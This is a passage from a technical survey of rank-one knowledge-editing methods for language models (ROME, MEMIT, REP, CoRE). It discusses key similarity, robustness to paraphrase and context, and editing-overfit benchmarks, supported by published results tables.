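| We left after lunch. The Space Needle is located in the city of | Text before the name | Different |
| Seattle's observation tower is located in the city of | The name itself | Different |
| Which city is home to the Space Needle? | The relation now comes before the name | Different |

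For "The Space Needle stands in", the released code's edit adds exactly the shift vector, so any failure must arise in later layers. For "Seattle's observation tower", the most likely cause of failure is that the edit delivers only a small fraction of that vector. Failures are harder to classify when text precedes the name, because that text changes the key and the tokens after the name can also draw on it directly through attention, bypassing the edited layer.

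CounterFact's paraphrases put unrelated text before the subject's name and new wording after it, as a prompt like "The orchestra went home early. The Space Needle can be found in" would. A low paraphrase score therefore doesn't show whether the key or the later layers caused the failures. An evaluator could find out by testing the unrelated text and the new wording separately. The paraphrases also keep the subject's name, so the score doesn't show whether the edit works when the subject is called by another name.

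### How similar the keys have to be

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, derive two limits on the similarity between the edit's key k* and the other keys that the layer receives. They measure it as

β(k) = kᵀC⁻¹k*

This is the whitened similarity, but not divided by the lengths of the two keys. ROME's update also divides by β(k*), which gives the delivered fraction when the same key is used throughout.

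To get from a key to an answer, they simplify the model. A single attention layer, with matrix W_V, carries the edited value from the subject to the end of the prompt. There the model gives each word a score, which is the product of the word's output vector w with the final hidden vector. Before the edit, the old object o leads the target o* by ε₁, and afterwards the target should lead by ε₂. The edit therefore has to shift the difference by their sum:

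(w_o* − w_o)ᵀ W_V β(k) v* > ε₁ + ε₂

The product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, which gives a lower limit for every key that belongs to the subject:

β(k) ≥ (ε₁ + ε₂) / (‖(w_o* − w_o)ᵀW_V‖ ‖v*‖)

For an unrelated key whose correct answer leads the target by ε₃, the same reasoning gives an upper limit, in which the maximum is over all words w:

|β(k)| ≤ ε₃ / (max ‖w − w_o*‖ ‖W_V‖ ‖v*‖)

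In a made-up example, "Seattle" leads "Paris" by 3 before the edit, and "Paris" should lead by 2.3 afterwards, which would give it a probability of about 91% if no other word competed. If the lengths in the first denominator multiply to 10, the tower's keys need a similarity of at least 0.53. If the correct answer for another landmark leads "Paris" by 2 and the second denominator is 20, that landmark's keys can have a similarity of at most 0.1.

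Both denominators contain the length of v*, so doubling it would lower the first limit to 0.265 and the second to 0.05. The edit could then reach more distant keys of the tower, but the tower's keys would still have to be 5.3 times as similar to k* as the other landmark's keys. A longer value cannot make up for keys that fail to separate the subject from everything else.

Only the lower limit is necessary under Yan and colleagues' assumptions, though they present both limits as requirements. If one of the subject's keys falls below the lower limit, the edit fails for that key. An unrelated key above the upper limit may still be harmless, because that limit assumes the value points in the worst direction. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that a real model has many layers between the edit and the answer.

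In Llama 2, they found that ROME makes the layer's output at the subject much longer than before. They take this as a sign that values must be large to influence distant keys, but a more likely explanation is that ROME pushes the target to a probability of 95%. Its search never encounters a key that receives only part of the shift vector, so it has no reason to lengthen the value for distant keys.

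### How far rewording moves the key

To see whether real keys meet the lower limit, Yan and colleagues took 100 CounterFact facts and changed the prompts in three ways. They put 512 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text before the prompt, replaced the subject with other names written by GPT-4o mini, or shuffled the tokens of the name. They measured each new key's similarity to the original key at layer 5 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and divided it by the original key's similarity to itself. A ratio of 0.4 therefore means the layer would add about 40% of the shift vector, if the update uses one key throughout.

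The table also shows how often ROME edits succeeded under these changes, measured on 400 other facts:

| Change | Similarity to the original key | ROME success, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Long unrelated text in front | 0.2 to 0.9 | 89.8 |
| Another name for the subject | Generally below 0.4 | 62.6 |
| Tokens of the name shuffled | Generally below 0.4 | 13.7 |

An edit counts as successful in this study only if the target becomes the most probable answer. CounterFact's usual test is less strict, requiring only that the target be more probable than the old object. This difference partly explains why ROME scored 63.8 on ordinary paraphrases in this study but 93.4 in Liu and colleagues' test of Llama 2.

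An edit often still works when the prompt's key is less similar to the stored key. Long contexts reduce this similarity by 10% to 80%, but only about one edit in ten fails. When the prompt uses another name for the subject, most edits still work, although the layer typically adds less than half of the shift vector. A fraction of the vector may be enough to put "Paris" ahead, because the target value is optimized to make the model nearly certain of the answer, which leaves a margin.

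The similarity ranges for other names and shuffled names are close, yet success differs by almost 50 points. The published ranges are too coarse to rule out a difference within them, but later layers may also use the value less effectively when the name is scrambled. A low score on shuffled subjects is not a defect in an editor, because shuffling removes the subject's meaning. One of them is "Slovenia" with its two tokens reversed, which names nothing. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this loss of meaning and say they use shuffled subjects to show how keys depend on token order.

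Other names for the subject are a more serious problem. In the main example, an edit moves Slovenia from Europe to Antarctica but fails when the prompt uses "Republic of Slovenia". Both names end in the same word, so reading the key at the subject's last token does not guarantee that the two names have similar keys.

Using the averaged key throughout the update, as r-ROME does, hardly changes this. r-ROME scored 61.7 on other names, compared with 62.6 for ROME. ROME's prefixes vary the text before the name but never the name itself, so the average contains no information about how the model represents the other names, however accurately it is computed.

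### Why a broader key also catches other subjects

An editor could include other names for the subject when averaging the key. A made-up example with two numbers per key shows the drawback. Let C be the identity matrix, so it drops out of the formula. The key for "Space Needle" is (4, 0), the key for a second name of the tower is (0, 4), and the key for another landmark is (2, 2).

| Key used for the edit | "Space Needle" receives | Second name receives | Other landmark receives |
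|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), one name | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| (2, 2), mean of both names | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The averaged key works for both names, but the other landmark now moves to Paris as well. No choice of key can avoid this, because the delivered fraction is linear in the key. A key halfway between two others receives the average of their fractions, so if both names get the full change, any key between their keys does too.

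The example uses convenient numbers, but the drawback is general. If n names have whitened keys that are equally long and at right angles to one another, an edit that uses the mean of those keys makes the full change for every name. The row of the update is then √n times as long as for a single name, so the typical effect on a randomly chosen unrelated key also grows by a factor of √n, which means it doubles with four such names.

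To find different subjects with similar keys, Yan and colleagues searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for the keys most similar to those of CounterFact subjects, leaving out texts with the same subject token. The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ends in "Kobe", for the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The closest match for the BMW Z3 ended in "Toyota Celica", another car. Editing Jordan's sport might therefore also affect Bryant's.

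The search shows that such pairs exist, but not how much harm they do. The scores, such as 3,898.8 for Jordan and "Kobe", are raw products. They would have to be divided by the subject's similarity to itself to give the fraction of an edit that would reach the other subject. The pairs are also the most extreme matches in a very large sample. The results include no test in which an edit to Jordan changes an answer about Bryant.

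### A trained adapter for the key

Yan and colleagues' remedy, the Robust Edit Pathway (REP), leaves the editor's update as it is and changes the keys before they reach W. It inserts a small trained network, the adapter, between the key and the matrix:

k̂ = gate(k) · proj(k) + k

The projection computes a correction that moves a key towards k*. The gate applies this correction to a token's key only if the gate's output reaches a threshold of 0.9. Because the gate switches on or off, its effect is not linear in the key. It could in principle correct the keys for both names of the tower without changing a landmark's key that lies between them, which a rank-one update alone cannot do.

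For each subject, training collects keys k_s from other names in various contexts and minimizes

L = −|(k̂_s / ‖k̂_s‖)ᵀ C⁻¹k*| + α MSE(k̂*, k*)

The first term rewards similarity to k*. It is divided by the length of the adapted key because the adapter otherwise increased the term by making keys longer. The second term, weighted by α, is a mean squared error that keeps k* itself from moving. Training takes ten steps and does not use the new object.

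Neither term of the loss includes keys of other subjects, so the loss does not directly train the adapter to keep facts about Kobe Bryant unchanged when someone edits a fact about Michael Jordan. That protection depends on the gate and its threshold. The absolute value in the first term is also odd, because it rewards a strongly negative similarity as much as a strongly positive one, and a negative similarity would make the layer subtract the shift vector.

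Yan and colleagues' headline improvement of 66.4 percentage points is for EMMET edits to Llama 2 with shuffled names that the adapter had seen in training. The same test on Mistral gave an even larger gain, from 16.7% to 95.2%. The results for names the adapter had not seen are more informative. In the table, each cell gives the percentage without REP and then with it, and locality is the share of related facts about other subjects that the edit leaves intact:

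| Model | Editor | New names for the subject | New shuffles of the name | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | ROME | 62.6 → 75.5 | 13.7 → 28.7 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
| Llama 2 | EMMET | 60.9 → 82.9 | 16.5 → 42.5 | 93.8 → 92.2 |
| Mistral | ROME | 71.8 → 84.8 | 14.3 → 41.6 | 94.1 → 92.8 |
| Mistral | EMMET | 73.5 → 90.2 | 16.4 → 58.7 | 92.5 → 89.9 |
| Qwen 2 | ROME | 62.7 → 75.6 | 18.1 → 65.4 | 95.6 → 91.0 |
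| Qwen 2 | EMMET | 70.5 → 89.2 | 30.0 → 87.1 | 92.5 → 76.4 |

REP raises ROME's success on new names by about 13 points in all three models. In long contexts, it adds only 1.5 points on Llama 2, where ROME already did well.

REP's effect on other subjects depends on the model. In Llama 2 and Mistral, ROME loses less than two points of locality, so the gate lets an edit reach more names without spreading much further. In Qwen 2, the loss is 4.6 points for ROME and 16.1 for EMMET. Qwen 2 also shows the largest gains on shuffled names. An adapter that matches almost any ordering of a subject's tokens probably also matches some other subjects, so part of the robustness measured by the shuffle test may be a lack of precision.

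The threshold controls this trade-off. Yan and colleagues found that raising it improved locality, while success on reworded prompts first held steady and then fell. REP also lowers success on the edited questions in zsRE, by 2.1 points for ROME in Llama 2 and 4.1 in Mistral. It needs extra training for each edit. Yan and colleagues tested it only on single edits, and two adapters for similar subjects might interfere with each other.

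### Keys diverge in deeper layers

The choice of layer to edit also affects how much the subject's key changes when the prompt is reworded. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the subject's key in the editing prompt with its key in a rephrased version for 500 facts from MQuAKE, a benchmark of questions that combine several facts. In GPT-J, the average cosine similarity between the two keys fell steadily from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25.

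They also edited single layers and asked about the new fact in other words. The table shows how often the model gave the new answer in two groups of MQuAKE facts, with 240 and 359 cases, alongside CounterFact scores for 100 facts:

| Edited layer | Rephrased questions, 240 cases | Rephrased questions, 359 cases | CounterFact paraphrases | CounterFact efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 79.7 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
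| 10 | 89.6 | 72.1 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 52.6 | 92.5 | 97.0 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 28.1 | 73.0 | 94.0 |

A key that stays similar across wordings in early layers would explain this pattern. This is plausible because each layer's attention brings more of the preceding text into the subject's token, so differences in wording accumulate. This matters most for questions such as "Which country is the Burj Khalifa located in?", where the relation comes before the name.

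He and colleagues suggest that the diverging keys are partly responsible for the failures, but they did not test this by correcting the keys. An edit in layer 20 also leaves fewer layers in which later tokens can retrieve and use the value. The drop in efficacy from 100 to 94 suggests a problem of this kind, because the efficacy test uses the editing prompt itself. Both explanations could be right.

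The similarity figures also can't be converted into delivered fractions, because they are plain cosines, which leave out C. In the example from the first section, the tower's key (10, 3) and the unrelated key (10, 0) have a cosine of 0.96, but the unrelated word receives only 10% of the change. A plain cosine of 0.80 between two versions of a prompt could therefore correspond to a much lower delivered fraction.

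He and colleagues propose Redundant Editing, which runs ROME separately on several layers of the original model and then applies all the changes together. With six layers between 5 and 20, success on rephrased questions rose to 97.5% and 91.6% in the two groups. But CounterFact's neighborhood score fell from 76.3 to 17.0, and fluency fell from 620.9 to 289.8, which indicates very repetitive text. Each edit alone is strong enough to make the target nearly certain, so six together probably change the model far more than needed. Editing more layers did not always raise success, since adding layer 15 to layer 5 lowered it from 79.7% to 59.6% in the larger group.

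### When the key matches but the value does not

Verma and colleagues tested across languages whether aligning the keys repairs the edit, as it should if keys are the whole problem. They gave layers 16 to 25 of Llama-3.1-8B extra training on translated facts. This training pulls together the internal vectors of the same subject in two languages and pushes apart those of different subjects. It also includes ordinary text prediction, which helps preserve the model's other abilities.

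The table shows how ROME's English edits at layer 20 carried over to other languages before and after this training. The third column gives the length of the part of the required shift that lies at right angles to the English shift vector, relative to that vector's length:

| Evaluation language | Delivered fraction | Part at right angles | Efficacy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 → 0.858 | 0.913 → 0.861 | 72.6 → 61.2 |
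| Hindi | 0.025 → 0.618 | 0.901 → 0.952 | 49.6 → 50.2 |
| Urdu | 0.015 → 0.517 | 0.882 → 0.941 | 46.7 → 59.2 |
| Chinese | 0.086 → 0.579 | 0.966 → 0.960 | 33.6 → 39.5 |

After training, the layer delivered a much larger fraction of the shift vector in every language, but the edit clearly worked better only in Urdu and Chinese. In German, the layer delivered four times as much of the shift vector, yet the edit worked less often. The training barely changed the component at right angles to the shift vector, and delivering more of the shift vector cannot supply that component.

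This is better evidence than a correlation, because Verma and colleagues changed the keys and observed the result. The test is confounded, though, because the training also altered how the later layers work and lowered the model's scores on a logical inference test by 4 to 8 points in every language. ROME's low starting efficacy in English in this setup also makes the comparison less reliable.

The same mismatch appears within English. For 21 facts, Verma and colleagues compared the edit's shift vector with the shift that another version of the same fact would need:

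| Other version | Part along the edit's shift vector | Part at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 0.556 | 0.718 |
| English, with the relation reversed | 0.522 | 0.829 |
| German translation | 0.591 | 0.826 |
| Hindi translation | 0.229 | 0.941 |

By this measure, reversing the relation from "The capital of X is Y" to "Y is the capital of X" leaves the edit about as far from what is needed as translating the sentence into German does. Even for a paraphrase, delivering the ideal 56% of the shift vector would leave an error with about half the vector's squared length.

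These figures probably overstate how often an edit fails. Many vectors may make "Paris" likely, and searches that start from two different prompts can end at different vectors even if either vector would work for both prompts. Across the four languages, the size of the mismatch correlated only weakly with the loss of editing success (0.11 to 0.22). CounterFact's high paraphrase scores also show that an imperfect shift is often enough to make the target more likely than the old object.

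### Contexts that bring back the old fact

The random text in CounterFact's paraphrases is unrelated to the edited fact, but in a real conversation the preceding text is usually related to it. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CHED, a benchmark that tests edits in such contexts. It contains 21,782 CounterFact facts, each with several sentences that could come before the editing prompt.

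They constructed the sentences from Wikidata, a database of linked facts:

1. For each fact, they collected every entity with a direct link to the subject, the old object or the new object. They call these hop words.
2. They kept the ten rarest hop words for each of the three, and from these chose the five closest in meaning to the subject or object concerned. In a trial with MEMIT, rare words disrupted edits much more than common ones.
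3. GPT-4o mini wrote a sentence of at most 20 words around each hop word that leads into the editing prompt.
4. It also wrote sentences that contain the subject, the old object or the new object itself.

One edit changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. A sentence about FIBA, basketball's international federation, is a context linked to the old object (basketball), and a sentence about Magic Johnson, another basketball player, is a context linked to the subject (Jordan).

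An edit counts as successful only if the model's next 50 tokens contain the new object and never mention the old one. This test catches outputs that give the new fact and then return to the old one, which a comparison of probabilities would miss. But it can be too strict, because after a sentence about Jordan playing basketball at school, an output could give the new fact and still reasonably mention basketball again.

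### Searching for a value with distracting prefixes

Park and colleagues' own method, CoRE, changes MEMIT's computation of the key and value in two ways. It replaces the generic prefixes with combinations of the subject, the old object and the new object, such as the subject followed by the old object. And it adds a penalty to the value search for differences between the model's hidden states under different prefixes:

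L_prefix = (λ / LD) Σ_ℓ Σ_{i<j} ‖h_i^ℓ − h_j^ℓ‖²

Here h_i^ℓ is the hidden state in layer ℓ under prefix i, L is the number of layers included, D is the length of each hidden state, and λ is the penalty's weight. Park and colleagues added the penalty because they found that MEMIT edits make hidden states differ more between contexts. If the search adds the same vector to a layer in every context, the differences at that layer don't change, so the penalty can only act through the layers above.

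They made 1,000 edits to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 with each method. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Text before the editing prompt | Unedited model | MEMIT | CoRE, new prefixes only | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 92.4 |
| Mentions the subject | 1.1 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 89.0 |
| Mentions the old object | 0.4 | 46.4 | 49.8 | 55.4 |
| Mentions the new object | 40.1 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 95.1 |
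| Linked to the subject | 0.9 | 82.2 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| Linked to the old object | 0.9 | 72.7 | 80.1 | 83.1 |
| Linked to the new object | 13.0 | 88.0 | 91.7 | 93.2 |

Sentences that are linked to the old object but don't name it reduce MEMIT's success by 18 points. CoRE cuts this loss to 9 points. The contexts that mention the new object are a weak test because the unedited model also "succeeds" in 40% of them, presumably by repeating a word from the context.

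CoRE's prefixes contain the same words as three of the test conditions, which gives it an advantage in those conditions. The linked contexts are a fairer test, and CoRE's improvements are just as clear there. On CounterFact's paraphrases, success rose from 73.2% to 79.7%, while specificity stayed at about 35%.

Meng and colleagues found that adding more random prefixes to ROME did not improve its score. CoRE's results suggest that the content of the prefixes matters more than their number. In Llama 3, the new prefixes account for 7.4 of the 10.4 points gained in contexts linked to the old object, and the penalty accounts for the rest. But in Mistral 7B, the penalty accounts for 5.6 of the 8.8 points. Park and colleagues did not apply either change to ROME, so the gains may differ for a single edit to one layer.

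An edit can also work across contexts while damaging the model's other knowledge and abilities. EMMET kept a success rate of 90.5% in contexts linked to the old object, higher than CoRE's. But its specificity was only 14.7%, and its score on a test of common-sense questions fell from 74.5 to 0.9.

### How the context does its damage

A distracting sentence changes the key, but that is probably not the main way it lowers success. Park and colleagues compared CHED's contexts with two less relevant kinds, this time looking only at the next ten tokens. With MEMIT, success was 86.5% after sentences linked to the old object, 88.2% when a random word replaced the hop word, and 92.4% after random sentences. Random sentences do less harm even though they also change the key. In a separate comparison, the hop word alone lowered success to 73.2%, almost as much as the full sentence, which lowered it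 to 72.7%.

The model's attention may explain this. At the end of the prompt, the context word that received the most attention was a hop word more often than chance would predict. Hop words can therefore steer the model toward basketball directly, whatever the edited layer adds at "Jordan". After CoRE edits, the model attended less to words linked to the old object and more to words linked to the new one. A larger change in the key after related sentences could also contribute, but Park and colleagues did not measure the keys.

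The same context does more damage when it comes from a user. Park and colleagues put it in a chat message to the model and had the model complete the edited fact in its reply:

| Method | Context | Plain text | User's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | Linked to the old object | 86.5 | 73.9 |
| MEMIT | Random sentence | 92.4 | 87.4 |
| CoRE | Linked to the old object | 93.8 | 84.9 |
| CoRE | Random sentence | 95.4 | 92.2 |

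They speculate that training on conversations makes models pay too much attention to what users write. The chat format may also contribute, because it inserts markers before the subject that were absent when the editor computed the key and value. With MEMIT, random sentences unrelated to the old fact lose 5 points when they are moved into a user's message. Sentences linked to the old object lose 12.6, so the format alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

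## How edited models overfit to the target

An edited model may give the target for every rewording of the edited fact, but also give it when a question has a different answer. *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency Editing Overfit. In the paper's main example, an edit changes the founder of Microsoft from Bill Gates to Steve Jobs. The edited model then answers "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended.

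Under a broad definition, an edited model overfits if it becomes more likely to give the target in reply to questions that mention or imply the subject or the relation, even when the correct answer has nothing to do with the target. For example, a person cannot be the answer to a question that asks for a college, so any probability that "Steve Jobs" gains there is a side effect of the edit.

A model that wrongly answers with the edit's target may still have the information it needs to answer correctly. One edit changed the country of Bhamdoun, a town in Lebanon, to Portugal, and the test question asked for the capital of the country where Bhamdoun is. After the ROME edit, GPT-J answered "Portugal", then named Lisbon as Portugal's capital in the next sentence. A fine-tuned GPT-J repeated "Portugal" over and over.

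### The EVOKE benchmark

To measure the problem, Zhang and colleagues built EVOKE, a benchmark of 1,489 false facts taken from CounterFact and from RippleEdits, a dataset about the consequences of edits. Two recall tasks test whether the model learned the new fact, and four overfit tasks test whether it gives the target where it shouldn't. For an edit that moves the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia, the tasks look like this:

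| Task | Example prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy (recall) | Spike Hughes originates from | Philadelphia |
| Paraphrase (recall) | Spike Hughes is native to | Philadelphia |
| Multi-hop reasoning (overfit) | Which food is Spike Hughes's home city famous for? | Cheesesteaks |
| Subject specificity (overfit) | The profession of Spike Hughes is | Musician |
| Relation specificity (overfit) | Max Mosley originates from | London |
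| Prefix distraction (overfit) | Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from | London |

A multi-hop question combines the edited fact with another fact already stored in the model. Some of the original questions revealed the type of answer, so even an unedited model could guess the new answer. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o reword those questions.

Three metrics matter most for the overfit tasks:

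- Direct probability (DP) is the average probability of the target. It should stay close to zero.
- Correct answer probability (CAP) is the average probability of the correct answer.
- The Editing Overfit Score (EOS) is the share of cases in which the correct answer is more probable than the target. Despite its name, a high score is good.

EOS ignores the size of the margin, as CounterFact's scores do, so it is best read together with the two probabilities.

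### GPT-J before and after ROME

ROME's edits to GPT-J were almost always successful on the recall tasks, with scores of 99.9 for efficacy and 99.3 for paraphrases. On the overfit tasks, the results before and after editing were, in percent:

| Task | DP | CAP | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop reasoning | 0.27 → 41.03 | 5.20 → 17.96 | 94.16 → 34.91 |
| Subject specificity | 0.63 → 54.15 | 6.95 → 1.80 | 80.35 → 6.77 |
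| Relation specificity | 0.31 → 2.51 | 9.43 → 8.41 | 84.28 → 79.64 |
| Prefix distraction | 4.60 → 26.13 | 17.08 → 12.62 | 64.81 → 32.57 |

When the question is about another property of the edited subject, the target receives more than half of the probability on average, and the correct answer is more probable than the target in only 7% of cases. This agrees with the drop Wang and colleagues found in GPT-J with their own questions. When the question is about the same relation but another subject, the target's probability rises by only about two percentage points.

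We would expect this contrast from an edit whose key represents the subject. The edited layer adds the same shift vector after "Spike Hughes" whether the rest of the sentence is about his origin or his profession, but usually adds only a small fraction of it after "Max Mosley". The edit acts more like a rule to output "Philadelphia" when Hughes is mentioned than like a new fact about where he comes from. Putting the relation first, as in "The profession of Spike Hughes is", can change the key, but evidently not enough to prevent overfitting.

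The two tasks use different edits, so some of the gap could come from the choice of facts. *REACT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes EVOKE as having 1,031 edits in its main part and 458 in a separate part for subject specificity.

On multi-hop questions, the correct answer became more than three times as probable after the edit, so GPT-J did make some use of the new fact. But the target's probability rose far more, and the target was usually more probable than the correct answer.

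Prefix distraction uses the same questions as relation specificity but puts the edited fact in front of them. In the unedited model, adding this sentence raises the target's probability from 0.31% to 4.60%, presumably because the model tends to repeat words from the context. After the edit, the probability with the sentence included is 26.13%. The question is about Max Mosley, but the prompt also contains the name "Spike Hughes", where the edited layer adds its shift vector. Later tokens can pick up the vector's effects through attention.

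### Other models and editors

Zhang and colleagues ran the same tests on GPT-2 XL and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The table gives the average probability of the target, in percent:

| Model | Method | Multi-hop | Other relations of the subject | Other subjects, same relation | Edited fact in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Unedited | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 5.01 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 23.32 | 35.39 | 1.01 | 44.99 |
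| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 16.75 | 22.68 | 0.85 | 32.19 |
| GPT-2 XL | Fine-tuning | 4.57 | 2.80 | 11.99 | 22.97 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 25.80 | 33.45 | 0.95 | 18.30 |
| GPT-J | Fine-tuning | 42.51 | – | 56.46 | 77.43 |
| Llama 2 | Unedited | 1.80 | 0.74 | 1.18 | 16.42 |
| Llama 2 | ROME | 21.66 | 21.82 | 2.09 | 22.80 |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 30.47 | 39.09 | 3.87 | 40.76 |
| Llama 2 | Fine-tuning | 27.71 | 9.74 | 23.12 | 51.48 |

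The missing entry is for fine-tuned GPT-J, whose published figures are hard to reconcile. The correct answer reportedly had an average probability of 0.38% but was more probable than the target in 61.5% of cases.

MEMIT, which also ties its edits to the subject's last token, shows the same pattern as ROME in all three models. Fine-tuning has the opposite effect in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, spreading the target further to other subjects than to other relations. Fine-tuning was tested on the same two sets of facts, so the choice of facts probably doesn't explain ROME's results.

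Zhang and colleagues also tested fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the weight changes. It raised the target's probability much less, but the model had little to overfit because it barely learned the edit. Paraphrase scores were only about 45 on the GPT models and 22 on Llama 2.

ROME did less damage to Llama 2 than to GPT-J. On multi-hop questions, Llama 2 assigned a higher average probability to the correct answer (24.98%) than to the target (21.66%). On questions about the subject's other properties, the target averaged 21.82% and the correct answer 15.23%.

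### Tests published in 2025 and 2026

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, repeated the EVOKE tests on newer models. They report the overfit rate, the share of cases in which the target is more probable than the correct answer, so here a low number is good:

| Model | Method | Multi-hop | Other relations of the subject | Other subjects, same relation | Edited fact in front |
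|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Unedited | 6.3 | 2.2 | 10.4 | 30.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | ROME | 32.6 | 57.4 | 15.5 | 45.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | MEMIT | 43.4 | 72.9 | 18.3 | 72.3 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | Unedited | 14.2 | 2.4 | 16.2 | 29.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | ROME | 40.5 | 50.9 | 19.4 | 37.0 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | MEMIT | 45.3 | 70.3 | 21.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | Unedited | 5.5 | 6.3 | 13.8 | 35.7 |
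| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | ROME | 30.2 | 67.3 | 18.4 | 43.0 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | MEMIT | 28.6 | 75.3 | 18.6 | 45.7 |

In every model, after ROME edits, the target ranks above the correct answer on at least half of the questions about the subject's other properties. On questions about the same relation for other subjects, that rate rises by only three to five percentage points.

Zhong and colleagues tested MEMIT on Llama 3.1 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. After editing, the target's average probability on the subject's other relations was 60.3% for Llama and 42.7% for Qwen, compared with 5.1% and 1.8% on other subjects. They report no results for the unedited models, so these figures don't show how much editing raised the probability.

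They also tested MEND, an editor that trains a second network to convert gradients into weight changes. MEND has no subject key, yet in Llama 3.1 the target received 68.0% on the subject's other relations and 1.1% on other subjects. Ye and colleagues found the opposite using MEND in the same model, with overfit rates of 26.0% and 60.1% respectively. The first pattern therefore probably doesn't require a subject key, although MEND's results seem to depend heavily on how it is trained.

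Both of these studies share authors with the original EVOKE paper, but He et al. ran an independent test using a different method. They edited a fact in GPT-J, such as which building is the tallest in the world, and then asked a two-step question that depends on it, such as which country that building is in. They counted the correct answers, then removed the first-step answer (here, the building) from the model's possible outputs and counted again. If a correct answer appeared only after the removal, the first-step answer had been blocking it.

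In the unedited model, the first-step answer blocked 3.2% of the answers that the model could otherwise give. This share rose to 29.8% after a ROME edit to layer 5 and to 38.9% after an edit to layer 10. With the layer 5 edit, removing the target raised the number of questions GPT-J answered correctly from 85 to 121, which shows that the additional answers were available to the model but ranked below the target.

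### How certain models are of edited facts

EVOKE measures the target's probability where the target is wrong. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, measured it where the target is right. They edited 1,000 CounterFact facts one at a time and compared the average probability of the new object with the probability that the unedited model gives to facts from its training:

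| Model | Facts from training | EMMET edits | AlphaEdit edits | MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 39% | 98% | 98% | 65% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 52% | 92% | 84% | 75% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 49% | 99% | 75% | 77% |

Gupta and colleagues summarize the results as 98 to 99% for AlphaEdit and EMMET, but only three of the six figures are that high. The EMMET results are the most relevant to ROME, because the two methods solve the same problem when editing a single fact.

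The baseline probably includes only facts that the models recall correctly, since GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer an average probability of just 6.4% on EVOKE's questions about other subjects, which are also from CounterFact. If so, edited facts get unusually high probabilities even compared with facts the models recall correctly.

The edited model becomes this certain partly by taking probability from harmless alternatives. An unedited model that has learned where the Space Needle stands still leaves some probability for continuing "The Space Needle is in" with "the" or "downtown". A search that only rewards "Paris" does nothing to preserve that probability.

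### Why the search might produce overfitting

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training prompts cause the overfitting. Every prompt in ROME's search has the target as its answer, except the neutral prompt in the KL penalty.

Ye and colleagues state this argument formally. The edit specifies a distribution over texts, and the search fits the model to it. A question about the founder's college has probability zero in that distribution, so it adds nothing to the loss. Two edited models can therefore fit the edit equally well and give opposite answers to the question. In their description, an editor could learn to give the new object when a prompt combines this subject with this relation, or whenever the subject appears. Both rules fit the edit, so other features of the method, such as the edited layer and the optimizer's settings, determine which one the model ends up with.

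Three experiments by Zhang and colleagues bear on this explanation, all with MEMIT:

- They wrote many facts into the model at once. Overfitting barely changed. This isn't strong evidence against the explanation, because each fact still had only its own few prompts.
- They replaced the prefixed copies of the editing prompt with five prefixed rewordings from GPT-4o. Paraphrase scores improved, but overfitting got worse on all four tasks.
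- They added five other facts about the same subject, so that the search also had to produce other answers. Overfitting decreased on all four tasks.

The second and third experiments suggest that the number of prompts matters less than whether any of them has an answer other than the target. Rewordings teach the model to give the target however someone phrases the question. The added facts had the same form as the subject specificity questions, so they had an advantage on that task, but this can't fully explain the improvement on the other three tasks.

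### Near-certainty as a cause

Gupta and colleagues attribute the overfitting to when the search stops. It continues after the target has become the most probable answer, and ROME's stopping rule corresponds to a target probability of about 95%. Stopping earlier might still make the model answer the editing prompt with the target, without the target displacing the answers to other questions.

They tested this by stopping the search earlier, which made edited facts less certain and improved most edit scores after 10,000 edits. They measured the edits' success, neighboring facts and general abilities, but not other properties of the edited subjects, so the experiment doesn't show how much early stopping reduces Editing Overfit.

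Comparing the two studies gives a reason to doubt that certainty about the target is the main cause of overfitting. If it were, MEMIT should overfit less than ROME, because in Llama 2 it left its targets less certain than EMMET did, at 75% compared with 92%. But in Zhang and colleagues' test of Llama 2, MEMIT overfitted more, with a target probability of 39.1% on the subject's other relations compared with 21.8% for ROME. The comparison is rough because the two studies may have used different settings, but it suggests that the target's probability on the editing prompt is a poor predictor of its probability on other prompts.

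### The size and direction of the value

The value may simply promote the target regardless of the question. He et al. favor an explanation of this kind, in which the edit adds a strong competing signal and leaves the old knowledge in place. In 46% of their cases, the original answer was still among the model's ten most probable tokens after the edit.

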